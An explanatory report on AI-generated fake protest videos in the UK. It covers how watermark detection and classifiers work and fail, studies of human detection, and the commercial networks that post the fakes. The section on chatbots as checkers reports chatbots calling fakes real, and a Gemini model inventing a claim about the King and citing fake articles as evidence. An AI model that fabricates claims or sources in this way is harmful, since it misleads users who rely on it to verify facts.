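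Animating a photograph takes less effort. Schenk used Gemini to turn the still picture of a robot into a video for his test, and the same method could animate a real photograph of a march taken from a tall building. The Portsmouth video that Full Fact traced to an old protest image was an animated photograph. A model would generate the movement and sound, but the streets and at least some of the people would come from a real event, perhaps years earlier.

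### Genuine pictures that people called fake

The closest documented case of a retouched photograph failing a SynthID check is from early 2026. The photographer Georg Berg took a picture of four elderly men in traditional Swiss dress and used Adobe Lightroom to separate them cleanly from the background. According to heise online's *Google's AI Blunder and Fresh Blood for MFT* (2026), Google's detector labelled the edited photograph AI-generated, although the file also had Content Credentials.

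heise online blames the precision of the editing, which it says left statistical patterns that the algorithm took for unnatural. That sounds more like a classifier than a watermark detector. A trained decoder can still mistake some other pattern for the watermark, so the explanation could be partly right. It's also possible that an AI feature somewhere in the editing process added a real watermark. In that case the detection was correct, and the mistake was to read it as "AI-generated".

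There may be other cases like Berg's picture. Tellerrandstories' *Novel Vulnerability Report* (2026), a submission to Google's programme for reporting flaws in its AI, alleges a "systemic false positive" in how SynthID treats professional photography. It warns that a false AI label could destroy a journalist's reputation and cost photographers money.

For video, the best-documented example comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, and involves a classifier instead of SynthID. Social media users ran a clip of the Israeli politician Benjamin Netanyahu in a café through a detection tool from the company Hive, which gave a 96.9% probability that the clip was AI-generated. Some of them then claimed this proved Netanyahu was dead. Other pictures and videos from the same café confirmed that the clip was real. Someone had apparently applied a filter or light edit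 that slightly blurred the background.

Those users concluded that the event never happened because software had detected AI. A SynthID detection is better evidence than a classifier's score because it relies on a deliberately embedded signal, but it can't justify that conclusion either. Other footage of the same place confirmed the Netanyahu clip, and a checker can look for such footage only if the place is known.

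### When the detector finds nothing

A missing watermark doesn't show that a video is real, since many AI tools never add one and some copies lose it. When OpenAI's checking tool finds neither a watermark nor metadata, it gives no definite answer about whether OpenAI's tools made the picture, because people can strip both. Even if OpenAI's tools didn't make it, another AI tool could have.

A negative result can still make it a little less likely that a video is AI-generated. Imagine 1,000 suspicious videos, half of them AI-generated, and suppose that 300 of the 500 fakes have a SynthID watermark. At the rates used above, about 29% of the videos in which the detector finds nothing are AI-generated, down from 50% before the test. If only 100 of the fakes have the watermark, the figure falls only to 44%. Nobody knows what share of the AI-generated videos on Facebook have the watermark, and that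 share will change whenever a popular new model appears without it.

People may wrongly use a negative result to certify footage as real. Gemini did something similar when it labelled the White House picture authentic. If the march reel had tested negative, its supporters could have posted a screenshot of the result as proof, and Full Fact would have had to rely on the other signs alone.

### From the watermark to the verdict

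The detection of watermarks in both the pictures and the sound of the march video makes it very likely that AI tools produced or processed both. This conclusion could be wrong only if two different decoders failed on the same file, or if the software around them misreported both results. Either is possible, given Gemini's record in 2026, but a repeat test would catch most such faults.

A detected watermark also makes a wholly generated scene the most likely explanation, since one prompt to a model that makes pictures and sound together is enough to produce it. It doesn't exclude an animated photograph or sharpened footage with new sound, but only the sharpened footage would support the post's claim. If someone animated a photograph of an old march, the video would be AI-edited rather than AI-generated at its origin, but it would still show movement that no camera recorded and an event that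 was not recent.

So the "other tell-tale signs" that Hutchinson mentions have to show that AI invented the crowd and didn't just retouch it. Visual glitches help, but they aren't decisive. Full Fact's *SNP edited image sows confusion online* describes a photograph, shared by the Scottish National Party and its leader, John Swinney, in April 2026, in which the lettering on some signs was distorted, faces were blurred and a few bodies seemed to merge. At least two dozen social media users questioned whether the picture was real. It came from a real press call in Edinburgh. The party said it had quickly edited the picture to bring out a billboard obscured by sunlight, and did not directly answer whether it had used AI. Agency photographs of a very similar scene showed the same kind of signs with clear lettering.

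Evidence from outside the file is stronger than a detected watermark. For the fake Birmingham protest of April 2026, The Independent's *Fact check* (2026), a round-up compiled by Full Fact, reports that the scene did not seem to match the layout of Centenary Square, and that West Midlands Police knew of no such protest. An AI sharpening tool would not normally change the square's layout. The march video's caption names no city, so assessing it depended more on signs inside the video.

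Full Fact's verdict is very probably right. The most useful further check would be to search for an older photograph or video that matches the reel's buildings and crowd. A match would show that the scene was edited with AI, and could reveal that the original showed a real march. If a thorough search found nothing, that would strengthen the case that AI generated the whole scene, though an unpublished original could still exist.

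## Checking a video without a watermark

A fact checker who finds no watermark can still look for errors in the scene, try to identify the place, search for older copies and ask people who would know about the event. Fact checkers used each of these methods on a fake crowd in 2025 or 2026. In three of the four cases below they also found a SynthID watermark, so the cases don't show how often fact checkers succeed without one.

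### Errors in the scene

On 21 May 2026, an account on Threads, Meta's text-based social network, posted a video of what it called a massive rally for Palestine in London. The video had more than 20,000 views, according to *AI-generated video claims to depict “massive UK protest for Palestine”* by Thai PBS Verify, the fact-checking service of Thailand's public broadcaster. Thai PBS Verify compared a frame with an online flag database and found the black stripe of the Palestinian flag in the wrong place. The stripes should be black, white and green from top to bottom.

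Thai PBS Verify treated this as firm proof that the video was not an authentic recording, but a single flag is not enough to prove that. A real marcher can hold a flag upside down, which puts the black stripe at the bottom, and a factory can misprint one. A black stripe in the middle, or the same mistake on dozens of flags, would be much harder to explain in real footage.

### The place

Full Fact's *Video shared with claims it shows a large ‘pro-Palestine’ demo in Japan* covers two clips that people presented as Japan's largest ever demonstration for Palestine. One shows thousands of people in a city street, and the other shows a crowd outside a stadium-like building. Emmanuelle Saliba of GetReal Security, a company that investigates AI fakes, told Full Fact that the building matched none of the known protest sites in Japan.

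This is moderate evidence, because people sometimes protest in new places and an investigator searching a whole country can miss a building. A mismatch with a named place is much stronger evidence. The fake Birmingham protest video shows the Library of Birmingham in the background, so Full Fact could compare the scene with the real Centenary Square next to the library.

The only location in the caption of the September march reel is "UK", so a checker would first have to recognise a building or street. The high viewpoint might help, because it should show more of the street pattern to compare with satellite pictures.

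### The date

Full Fact found that the crowd picture shared as showing the Unite the Kingdom march of 16 May 2026 had been online since at least February. This is the strongest evidence against a caption in any of the four cases, because it doesn't depend on judging how the picture looks.

An early date doesn't show how a picture was made, though. The old video of a crowd running through Sheffield was real, and it failed the same check. The check also can't rule out a new fake, which has no older copies to find. An older copy of the march reel would show that the march was not recent, and might lead to whoever posted the reel first.

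A reverse image search, which looks for copies of a picture online, can also return information about how it was made. When Full Fact searched for a frame from the Japan video, Google described it as "Made with Google AI".

### Independent reports

The caption of the Birmingham video said more than 500 people had gathered to protest against the government. The post had over 6,800 likes. West Midlands Police knew of no such protest, and Full Fact found no credible news reports of one.

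How much the police statement proves depends on whether the police would have known about a march. They might not hear about 30 people outside a shop, but they would very probably hear about 500 people with flags and banners in the centre of Birmingham. Local reporters and passers-by would probably have noticed too, so the lack of any other coverage makes the statement more convincing.

Asking the police is less useful when a fake shows something that did happen. A real pro-Palestine march took place in London five days before the Threads post, so the police would have confirmed that one had happened. Thai PBS Verify had to show that the video didn't come from that march. The September reel poses the same problem because its caption could refer to any recent march.

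### How a classifier reaches "99.9%"

Thai PBS Verify also put the London video through a classifier from the American company Hive, which gave a 99.9% probability that AI had made it.

According to Hive's *Image and Video Detection*, the company trained its model on millions of AI-generated images and human-made ones, including photographs, art and memes. During training, such a model learns which visual patterns are more common in each group. Hive's *AI-Generated and Deepfake Content Detection Playground* explains what happens to a video:

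1. The software splits the video into frames.
2. It gives each frame one score for "AI-generated" and another for "not AI-generated", which add up to 1.
3. Further scores estimate which generator made the frame, and a separate pair covers the sound.
4. Hive advises customers to treat the video as AI-generated if any frame scores at least 0.9.

The 99.9% is therefore a score of 0.999. It means that the patterns in at least one frame look far more like the AI examples than the human-made ones, not that 999 out of every 1,000 videos with this score are AI-generated. To find out what proportion are, someone would have to collect many videos with scores near 0.999 and establish independently how many were fake. The real clip of Netanyahu in a café scored 96.9%, also well above Hive's threshold.

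A classifier looks for side effects of the generation process rather than a single deliberate signal like a watermark. These side effects vary from model to model, and some resemble the effects of filters or poor cameras in real footage.

A high Hive score for the September reel would be useful additional evidence, because a fault in Google's detector should not affect it.

### Tests on recent AI video

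The most recent large test gives little reason to trust a classifier alone. In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) ran 18 classifiers on 10,000 videos, about 70% of them AI-generated or AI-edited. They first compressed each video one to 20 times, using settings measured on real uploads to platforms such as TikTok, WhatsApp and Instagram.

With each classifier set to flag only 1% of the real videos, the best, WaveRep, caught 14.1% of the fakes. At that setting, a positive result is about 14 times as likely for a fake as for a real video. Based on Google's figures for SynthID on still images, a detection is roughly 1,000 times as likely for a marked picture as for an unmarked one.

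More sensitive settings catch more fakes but also flag many more real videos as fake. D3, the best classifier on two broader measures, caught 74% of the fakes at its usual setting but wrongly flagged 44% of the real videos.

Compression explains part of the failure. Researchers often measure a classifier by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random fake higher than a random real video, so guessing gives 50%. WaveRep's AUC fell from 93% to nearly 50% within five rounds of compression. A reel that people have downloaded and reposted several times may have been compressed that many times.

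*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* tested material closer to a protest, including politics and large public events. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) took 1,830 real clips and had nine video models continue the scene from the first frame of each. Seven conventional classifiers averaged an AUC of 44% to 57%, depending on the video model. The researchers then simulated heavy reposting by compressing the clips, shrinking them, cutting the frame rate and adding a news logo. After this, a different group of classifiers, built on AI models that process both pictures and text, caught 1.4% of the fakes, down from 46%.

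Hive was not among the classifiers in either test, so these results don't give an error rate for the Thai PBS check. Commercial tools may do better if their makers keep retraining them. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine classifiers, all trained on an older collection of manipulated faces, on recent AI videos of people speaking. The best had an AUC of only 69.7%. After the team retrained it on clips from a newer model, its AUC on Google's Veo 3.1 rose from 76.6% to 95.6%, although the training data included no Veo clips. Its performance on Kling 3.0, another company's model, didn't improve.

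The 2026 New York Times article *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* reports more than 1,000 scans with over a dozen detectors and chatbots available to the public. Only a few could analyse video. Their results were mixed, though they did well at recognising real footage. The newspaper advised readers to support any result with other research.

*Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) tested five tools on 15 genuine news pictures from the Iran war, and Hive got all 15 right. But the sample was small, and a tool that wrongly flags one real picture in ten would still get a perfect score about a fifth of the time. Trying several tools may not settle the matter either, because when the study added edited versions of the pictures, at least one tool disagreed with the others on 35 of the 45 images.

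### How well people tell the difference

In most recent experiments, people do somewhat better than guessing at telling AI videos from real ones. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 87 people the same 36 clips, half of them real. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 American adults 18 clips each, including AI clips from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Three of the teams that tested classifiers or built test collections for them also tested people.

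| Study | People | What the videos showed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 87 | Film, history and nature scenes | 60% overall |
| Xue and colleagues | 973 | Everyday scenes | 62.5% overall |
| Shykula and colleagues | About 118 | One person speaking | 52.6% of AI videos, 76.0% of real ones |
| Liang and colleagues | 20 | Crises and public events | 60.3% of AI videos, 71.9% of real ones |
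| Liu and colleagues | 225 | A mix including crime, disasters and war | 54.7% overall |

The 225 participants in the study by Liu and colleagues did no better than if they had called every clip fake, which would have scored 54.5% because 12 of the 22 clips were fake. The 13 AI specialists among them did no better than the students.

Videos from Google's models were harder to spot than the average AI video. Sarfraz and colleagues found that people recognised only 43% of the clips Veo 3 made from written prompts, and Shykula and colleagues found 47.5% for Veo 3.1. These figures are the most relevant if a Google model made the September reel, but they come from small sets of clips, and Shykula and colleagues' clips show one speaker, not a crowd.

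Most of these experiments removed sound that might have given some fakes away. But the participants knew they were looking for AI. People scrolling through Facebook usually aren't looking for it, so they probably miss more fakes than the participants did.

The British public seems to know that it is hard to tell whether a video is genuine or AI-generated. In a YouGov poll of UK adults at the end of March 2026, reported by Full Fact (2026), only 3% said they found it very easy. The poll measured confidence, so it doesn't show how many people can do it.

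Participants in Xue and colleagues' experiment expected to get 62% of the clips right on average, which was almost exactly what they achieved. But when asked to rank themselves against other Americans, they placed themselves about 13 percentile points too high. Those who were too certain of their individual judgements were also more willing to share the videos. The experiment can't show that overconfidence causes sharing, but it suggests that people who share a fake video of a march may be among the least likely to check it.

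### Whether visual glitches still help

Visual glitches are becoming less common. In January, The Markup (2026) published a test of dance videos from Sora 2, Veo 3.1, Kling 2.5 and Hailuo 2.3. In about a third of the clips, the dancer's appearance changed between frames or their limbs moved abnormally. These problems were more frequent and more severe in late 2024.

Some models may already make videos with no signs of AI generation that a viewer can see. Shykula and colleagues' participants called only 25.2% of the clips that the model LTX 2.3 had made from a still picture of a speaker fake, close to the 24.0% of real videos they also called fake. Some classifiers did much better on the same clips, with AUCs above 80%, so the clips apparently still contain traces that software can measure but people can't see.

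A crowd is harder for a video model than one speaker, since it contains many bodies, flags and signs that all have to stay consistent. The Birmingham video had nonsense lettering on protest signs, groups of people who blurred unnaturally, and buses and cars travelling backwards. The backwards traffic is good evidence of AI generation because poor picture quality can't cause it, and playing a real clip in reverse would make the people move backwards too.

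Blurred faces and merging figures are weaker evidence because compression and poor cameras can produce similar effects. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, people called about one in three real clips AI-generated. Comparing a detail with a reliable picture reduces guesswork. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, describes a video in which passengers in a queue change shape and police vests don't match those in verified photographs of the Australian Federal Police.

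Some signs of AI generation go out of date as models change. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Full Fact that both clips in the Japan video were under eight seconds long, which was typical of video generators at the time. Clip length doesn't help identify videos from models that make longer clips, and an editor can trim real footage to eight seconds.

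Glitches are therefore still worth looking for in a crowd video, and an impossible event such as backwards traffic can be almost conclusive evidence that the video is AI-generated. But a lack of visible glitches is now very weak evidence that a camera recorded it.

### Chatbots as checkers

Many people ask a chatbot whether a video is real. In February 2026 Full Fact began testing how chatbots answer such questions. Just before publishing a fact check, its reporters put a neutral question about the claim to Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three versions of Gemini (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro). They asked again after publication.

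In five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major chatbot errors, 33 before publication and six afterwards. One entry can cover the same mistake by several chatbots, so the number of wrong answers was higher. The 39 errors can't be converted into an error rate without the total number of questions.

Several of the mistakes involved crowds. Grok identified the fake cost of living protest video as real, and continued to do so after Full Fact published its check. It also accepted an AI-generated picture of a rally in Wigan against the party Reform UK as real, while ChatGPT mistook the same picture for a car boot sale. Three Gemini models and ChatGPT mistook a real video of the September 2025 Unite the Kingdom march for footage of the May 2026 march. Chatbots can also mistake real footage for AI-generated video, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did with a video of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates.

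OpenAI and Google both objected to the design of Full Fact's test. Full Fact had used the companies' developer channels instead of the ordinary apps, and Google said the Gemini models were out of date. OpenAI said the questions contained links to social media posts, not the pictures or videos themselves. This seriously limits what the test can show about visual checks, since a chatbot that can't open a post can only guess or search for reports about it. Google said Gemini's website "consistently debunked" the same claims when it retested them, but it ran those tests after Full Fact had contacted it, when Gemini could probably find the published fact checks.

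In an earlier test, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026, *AI Fools Itself*) avoided the problem with links by uploading the files. They made 20 false news videos with OpenAI's Sora, removed the visible logo, and asked Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini two questions about each video: "is this real" and "is this AI-generated". Grok failed to identify the video as AI-generated in 95% of its answers, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Gemini in 78%, counting refusals to answer as failures. With the logo still in place, Grok failed 30% of the time and ChatGPT 7.5%, while Gemini made no mistakes.

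These results apply to models from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may do better. A chatbot can still help a checker find an older copy of a video or a police statement, as long as the checker reads the source. In Full Fact's test, one Gemini model generated a false claim that the King had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

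## Similar fake protest videos and who posts them

The pro-Palestine reel was one of several fake marches for different causes. In the same week, Full Fact found AI-generated crowds marching for "unity" in London and waving England flags in Manchester. Earlier that month, Full Fact's *Fake images of Portsmouth small boats protest circulate online* (2026) covered AI images shared alongside claims about anti-migrant protesters. Another fake march, full of Union Jacks, followed in November.

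Fake videos for opposed causes had also appeared on the same day, 21 May 2026. The fake video of a London march for Palestine that Thai PBS Verify checked appeared on Threads, and the fake cost of living interview appeared on Facebook. Five days earlier, real marches for Palestine and for Tommy Robinson's Unite the Kingdom had taken place in London.

The table lists seven of these videos, oldest first. The earliest is presented as a British "No Kings" protest, part of a series of demonstrations against President Trump. Briceño (2025) checked it for the American site PolitiFact in *Video that supposedly shows ‘No Kings’ protest in the United Kingdom*. Full Fact checked the latest in *AI-generated protest video shared thousands of times online* (2026). Some of the evidence on that video comes from *英國大規模抗議影片瘋傳 查核證實全由 AI 生成造假* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Full Fact's check.

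| Video | Date | Caption or spoken words | Apparent cause | Evidence that it is fake | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK "No Kings" protest | Posted 18 October 2025 | "This No Kings protest in the UK against Trump…" | Opposition to Trump | Visible label of Google's Veo, gibberish chants, people with missing limbs | Over 154,000 views on X in two days |
| Cost of living interview | Posted 21 May 2026 | "Just a real man from the crowd…" | Anger about bills, immigration and NHS waiting lists | SynthID in pictures and sound, flags that merge, streets that match nowhere in London | Over 3,000 reactions, hundreds of shares |
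| "Halal standards" march | Checked August 2026 | "Massive Crowds Shut Down London Demanding Halal Standards!" | Access to halal food | SynthID in pictures and sound, distorted faces, garbled signs, no reports of such a march | Hundreds of comments from people who believed it |
| London "unity" march | Checked 23 September 2026 | "A massive crowd fills the streets of Central London…" | "Unity", with Union Jacks and England flags | SynthID, a police officer who merges into a marcher | Not known |
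| Manchester crowd | Checked 25 September 2026 | "Do you stand with this massive crowd?" | None stated, but many England flags | SynthID, people who appear from nowhere or vanish into others | Not known |
| Pro-Palestine march | Checked 29 September 2026 | "UK peoples Stand with Palestine…" | Support for Palestine | SynthID in pictures and sound, other signs of AI | Not known |
| Union Jack march | Checked 27 November 2026 | "The mainstream media refuses to show you this." | Patriotic protest, with a complaint about the media | SynthID in pictures and sound, garbled signs, marchers who walk backwards | Thousands of shares |

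All seven have a watermark or visible label from a company that marks its AI content. Fact-checkers may never publish a check of a fake made with a tool that adds no mark, so the table can't show what share of fake marches come from Google's tools.

A man in the Union Jack video claims that the mainstream media is hiding the march and, according to 林, asks viewers to share the clip. Searching for news reports is a standard check, but viewers who find none may take that as confirmation of his claim. Large marches with the same flags took place in London in September 2025 and May 2026, but Full Fact found nothing similar in the weeks before this video spread.

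### Campaigning, discrediting and engagement bait

A fake march video could come from a campaigner who wants a cause to look popular, an opponent who wants to discredit it, or someone who only wants reactions, comments and shares, whatever the subject (engagement bait). The video may look the same in all three cases, so the better evidence of motive is usually in the caption, the account's other posts and whether the poster earns money from it.

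A campaigner's account should have backed the same cause for some time, with real footage as well as fakes. Its posts should ask for something the cause can use, such as a signature, a donation or attendance at the next march. Of the seven videos, the "No Kings" video comes closest to this pattern. Briceño traced it to a TikTok account that had posted an AI-generated "No Kings" crowd in Philadelphia in June 2025. A day after posting the British scene, the account posted an almost identical version set in Washington. The account kept to one cause, but it described itself as a news source, not a campaign, and reusing a scene for two countries is also an easy way to get two posts out of one idea. The X user whose post had 154,000 views called the protest "amazing" and attacked Trump, which looks like sincere support, but that user was sharing someone else's video.

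Opponents of a protest movement can fake videos of its supporters behaving badly. *FAKE Video Shows Pro-Palestinian Activists Smashing The Albion Arms Pub In England* (Payne, 2026) examined a clip that the account @britspatriots posted on 11 May 2026, five days before the two big London marches. Payne found no credible evidence that activists had attacked the pub, and a detection tool rated the video as probably AI-generated. A supporter of Palestine would have little reason to make it. Even so, the account's patriotic name is weak evidence of a political motive, because commercial pages choose such names too. A long record of posts attacking the same group, with no sign of income from them, would be better evidence.

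A less direct way to discredit a movement is to circulate a fake video of its marches and then use the fake to cast doubt on genuine footage. J. Rosenbaum, an AI expert at the Australian university RMIT, raised this possibility in Tariq (2025), *AI demonstration videos distort reality at a time of genuine global protests*. To establish that motive, an investigator would need to show that the same people were behind both the fake and the later claims that genuine footage was fake.

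Engagement bait is easier to recognise. *London Calling To Stop Falling For Fake UK Protest Videos* (Payne, 2026) describes a set of TikTok videos of British protests with imitation news banners, vague talk of "the current situation in our country" and arrows pointing to the like and share buttons. Some ask viewers to comment with the name of their city. In one, a woman surrounded by demonstrators tells people who care about children and families to follow her profile. Two of the accounts mostly posted flirtatious videos of AI-generated women, with UK protest videos in between, so they seem unlikely to have been part of a political campaign.

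The Manchester caption, "Do you stand with this massive crowd?", fits this pattern. Supporters and opponents can both answer it in a word, and either answer adds a comment. The caption doesn't mention what the crowd wants, who organised the protest or when it took place, which a campaigner would normally want people to know. But "stand with" is ordinary campaign language, and a sincere supporter could have written the caption. Full Fact gives no motive. If the account had also asked people to stand with a pro-Palestine crowd, the campaigning explanation would be very hard to defend.

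The "halal standards" march is a harder case because the cause Muslims appear to be campaigning for, better access to halal food, is probably misleading. The caption stresses that they "shut down London", which is more likely to annoy people than to win them over, and Full Fact found no evidence of a real march. The charity believes the AI videos of British Muslims it checked earlier are part of a trend of "ragebait", content designed to make people angry so that they engage with it. Engagement is therefore the most likely motive for the halal video too, although the video would also suit someone who dislikes Muslims.

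However, people who post hostile videos may do it for money rather than out of hostility. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026) is about a man in Pakistan who ran Quran accounts alongside a Facebook page of anti-Muslim videos for British viewers. He told the reporters that his English was poor and that he hadn't looked at what the videos said. The reporters doubted that he could have missed all the visual clues, but accepted that he was doing it for the money.

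No source gives a motive for the pro-Palestine reel. The closest precedent is the pair of fake Japanese demonstrations for Gaza in 2025, which Tariq traced to a TikTok user who regularly posted AI-generated videos. Rosenbaum said the creators of the fake protests in that article were hoping to cash in on a popular subject. Money is therefore a plausible motive for faking a pro-Palestine march, but this isn't evidence about the person who posted the September reel.

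### Full Fact's investigation of pages about politicians

In spring 2026, Full Fact looked into a group of Facebook pages that posted invented, mostly flattering stories about British politicians. In one, the Reform UK leader, Nigel Farage, and his partner bought a failing shelter and rescued 47 dogs. The post received 40,000 "like" and "love" reactions and more than 4,000 comments, including one from a user who thought the story would help Farage politically. Other stories featured the former prime minister Rishi Sunak, Reform's Zia Yusuf and the Restore Britain leader Rupert Lowe.

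Full Fact's *The Facebook pages using AI to flood feeds with bizarre fake stories* describes an investigation that others could largely repeat. The charity recorded more than 100 posts from 11 pages, with over 380,000 reactions in total. It checked the pictures for SynthID, the visible Gemini label and visual distortions, and asked the politicians' offices about the stories. Sunak's office said a post about him recovering from a medical procedure was "not factual". Reform UK said the claims about Farage and Yusuf were false as far as it knew, and that it had no connection with the pages.

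To find out who ran the pages, Full Fact used two records that Meta publishes. One is the "Page transparency" panel, which gives the location of the accounts that manage a page. Although the pages had names such as "Britain Awakens" and "Political Brief UK", ten of the 11 had at least one manager listed in Vietnam, sometimes alongside another in the United States or Hong Kong. The eleventh had no location listed. Full Fact could not confirm the locations independently, and the people running the pages didn't reply to its messages.

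The other record is Meta's library of adverts, which shows that all 11 pages had paid to advertise to people in the UK. Their adverts, more than 60 in total, reached an estimated 220,000 accounts, though some accounts may have been counted more than once. Many adverts used a picture of Farage and a line such as "If you still stand by this man, press here". This appeal is very close to the Manchester caption, but the similarity doesn't link the video to these pages.

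Many of the pages also used the comments to send people to outside websites, which had longer versions of the stories and adverts for products such as PDF readers. Some of those sites mentioned Vietnam in their terms and conditions. Full Fact found no evidence that the politicians or their parties were involved. Money is the obvious explanation, but Full Fact said it couldn't be certain. Meta did not clarify whether any of the pages were in its payment scheme.

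All 11 pages are now gone, but only after outsiders complained. Several (four, by subtraction) stayed up until March 2026, when BBC Wales, which was reporting on the same kind of post, contacted Meta. Another page disappeared later. Meta removed the last six in the week Full Fact contacted it, for breaking its rules on harmful misinformation and "inauthentic behaviour".

These pages mostly posted still pictures and stories about individuals, so the investigation is only indirect evidence about who makes fake protest videos. But it shows that people on the other side of the world can run a page with a British name and strong views on British politics.

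### Networks run from abroad

A network in Sri Lanka is a closer match, because many of its lifelike AI images showed marches and protests, with slogans about "taking back Britain" on the banners. *Hate for profit* (2025), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a group that studies extremism and disinformation, identified 89 Facebook pages and 39 groups with a combined audience of 1.6 million. ISD carried out the investigation with the Bureau of Investigative Journalism.

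ISD's researchers began with a few suspicious pages found while monitoring hate speech, then traced their connections to other pages. They looked for pages that followed one another, ran nearly identical adverts and gave false British addresses. They also looked for repeated mistakes in English, such as "fallow" for "follow". "UK peoples" in the pro-Palestine caption is a similar mistake, but ISD relied on many signs together.

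Most of the pages posted harsh anti-migrant material, but some of them occasionally shared pro-immigration posts, which ISD took as a further sign that the operation was commercial. Stronger evidence came from the operator, who ran an online "academy" that taught people to make money on Facebook. In his training videos, he explained that political subjects had the best chance of going viral quickly.

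The network didn't depend on AI. Its most popular post used real images of the September 2025 Unite the Kingdom rally and had 8.3 million views. That same day, the operator asked managers of the "UK pages" to report their numbers. Real marches can therefore serve the same business as AI-generated ones, which are useful mainly when there is no real march to post.

Several other investigations found similar operations:

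- DeSmog's *Sri Lankan ‘Grifters’ Pumping Out AI ‘Energy Policy Rage Bait’* (2026) identified 13 pages or groups posting AI content about British energy, at least four of them managed from Sri Lanka. A typical post asked "Should the UK produce its own fuel again?" The posts that DeSmog reviewed had at least 64,000 likes.
- Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Facebook's News Slop Economy*, traced 340 pages, largely run from Vietnam, that targeted Canada, the United States, the UK and the rest of Europe. The pages reused one story template for politicians from opposing parties.
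- The research group Reset Tech found more than 150 anonymous YouTube channels with anti-Labour videos and almost 1.2 billion views in 2025, according to a Guardian report that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025) republished in part. The Guardian described the people behind them as opportunists seeking to profit from political division.

The Vietnamese network is the clearest example of content without a political side. It praised one party's leader and then told the same story about a rival, which makes little sense for a campaigner but good sense for a business reusing a story that has already worked. Lavigne and colleagues counted 355,296 posts since the start of 2025 and more than 95 million reactions, comments and shares, an average of about 270 per post. That is far fewer than the cost of living interview received, but the network made up for it by posting more, with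 3,919 posts on its busiest day.

Some fakes about British politics come from within the UK. DeSmog found similar energy posts on accounts that supported Reform UK and Restore Britain. ISD found that two Reform politicians had shared material from the Sri Lankan network. Posts made for money can thus help a political campaign when sincere supporters share them.

### How a fake crowd earns money

Facebook can directly pay people who post videos. Meta introduced its current content monetisation tool in October 2024 and, at the time of ISD's report, offered it to a limited number of creators. It covers reels, longer videos, photos and text posts, and earnings depend on views, plays and engagement. The payments come from adverts placed with the content and from bonuses for posts that do well. DeSmog reports that AI-generated content can qualify.

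Under such a scheme, an angry comment earns as much as an admiring one unless Meta's formula discounts it, so a question like the one under the Manchester video makes commercial sense. Under Meta's rules, inflammatory content about immigration may earn less or nothing, but ISD found that the company enforced these rules poorly.

The man in Pakistan told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that he earned about $1,500 a month from a single page, Britain Today, which had 192,000 followers. He said he had learned the trade from YouTube tutorials and from other creators, whom he paid. One tutorial he recommended shows a process that requires no knowledge of British politics. The user asks Gemini for trending news, pastes a summary into the video editor CapCut to turn it into a video, and uses ChatGPT to make the cover picture.

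He also said of his protest footage, "those videos I pick from Twitter or TikTok". So a page that posts a fake march for money may have taken it from someone with a different motive. The November video of Union Jacks appeared in at least two Facebook reels.

Geeth Sooriyapura, the Sri Lankan behind the academy, claims to have earned much more: $300,000, according to Tamil Guardian's *Sri Lankan influencer cashes in on UK anti-migrant disinformation*. He has a reason to exaggerate, since he sells courses on how to make money this way. In an interview with the Bureau that DeSmog quotes, he said he targeted old people because "they are the ones who don't like immigrants". He denied running the energy pages, although one of them appeared on screen in his tutorials.

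A page outside Meta's scheme can still earn money by sending readers to a website full of adverts, as many of the Vietnamese pages did. Lavigne and colleagues found that Google's advertising systems and other automated exchanges placed adverts on such sites for companies and public bodies that did not know what they were funding. Google may therefore handle the adverts that fund a false picture as well as provide both the tool that generated it and the watermark that shows it is fake.

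Invented political stories already attracted large audiences before the fake marches of 2026. Full Fact's *New wave of fake stories about curbs on personal freedoms* (2025) counted at least 45 new false claims in about three months, including a £500 "Christmas decoration tax", in videos with millions of views. Removing pages has not stopped the business. After Meta took down the energy pages that DeSmog reported, similar ones soon appeared. Operators can set up a new page for almost nothing and repost the old videos.

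## Fact-check ratings, AI labels and the law

A viewer could learn in three ways that the march reel is AI-generated. A fact checker can rate the post, Facebook can add its own AI label, or a law can require the AI company or the person who used its tool to disclose it.

| Response | Who applies it | What triggers it | What a viewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check rating | A fact checker, after which Meta adds the notice and penalties | A misleading post that the fact checker chooses to review | A warning with the fact checker's findings |
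| AI label | Facebook, or the person posting | Data that an AI tool left in the file, or the poster's own disclosure | A short "AI info" label |
| Legal duty | The AI company, or the person using its tool | Making or publishing AI content that the law covers | A disclosure, or nothing if the law asks only for a hidden mark |

### Meta's ratings in the UK

Meta still ran its fact-checking programme in the UK in September 2026. Full Fact is one of several partners, which at the start of 2025 also included Reuters and FactCheckNI. Software identifies likely misinformation using signals such as comments expressing disbelief. Meta may show these posts lower in people's feeds until someone reviews them. Fact checkers can also find posts themselves, and they choose the ratings independently of Meta.

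Meta's *Content that fact-checkers prioritise* excludes politicians' speech, general opinion and posts with no verifiable claim from fact-checking. The caption, "UK peoples Stand with Palestine", is closer to a slogan than a claim and probably would not have qualified on its own. The footage made the post checkable because it appears to show a real event.

Fact checkers can choose from six ratings: false, altered, partly false, missing context, satire and true. According to Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use*, "altered" covers pictures, sound or video that someone has edited or synthesised in a way that could mislead people into believing something with no basis in fact. This includes media created entirely with AI. "False" covers media presented in a false context, such as an old video with a new date, and media that contains a false claim but hasn't been edited misleadingly.

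Full Fact almost certainly rated the pro-Palestine reel "altered". Its article uses the word "FAKE", but that isn't one of Meta's ratings. Four days earlier, Full Fact had rated the Manchester crowd video "altered" because it "isn't real and has been made with artificial intelligence". It gave the same rating, for much the same reason, to the Birmingham protest, the cost of living interview and the Japanese demonstration for Palestine.

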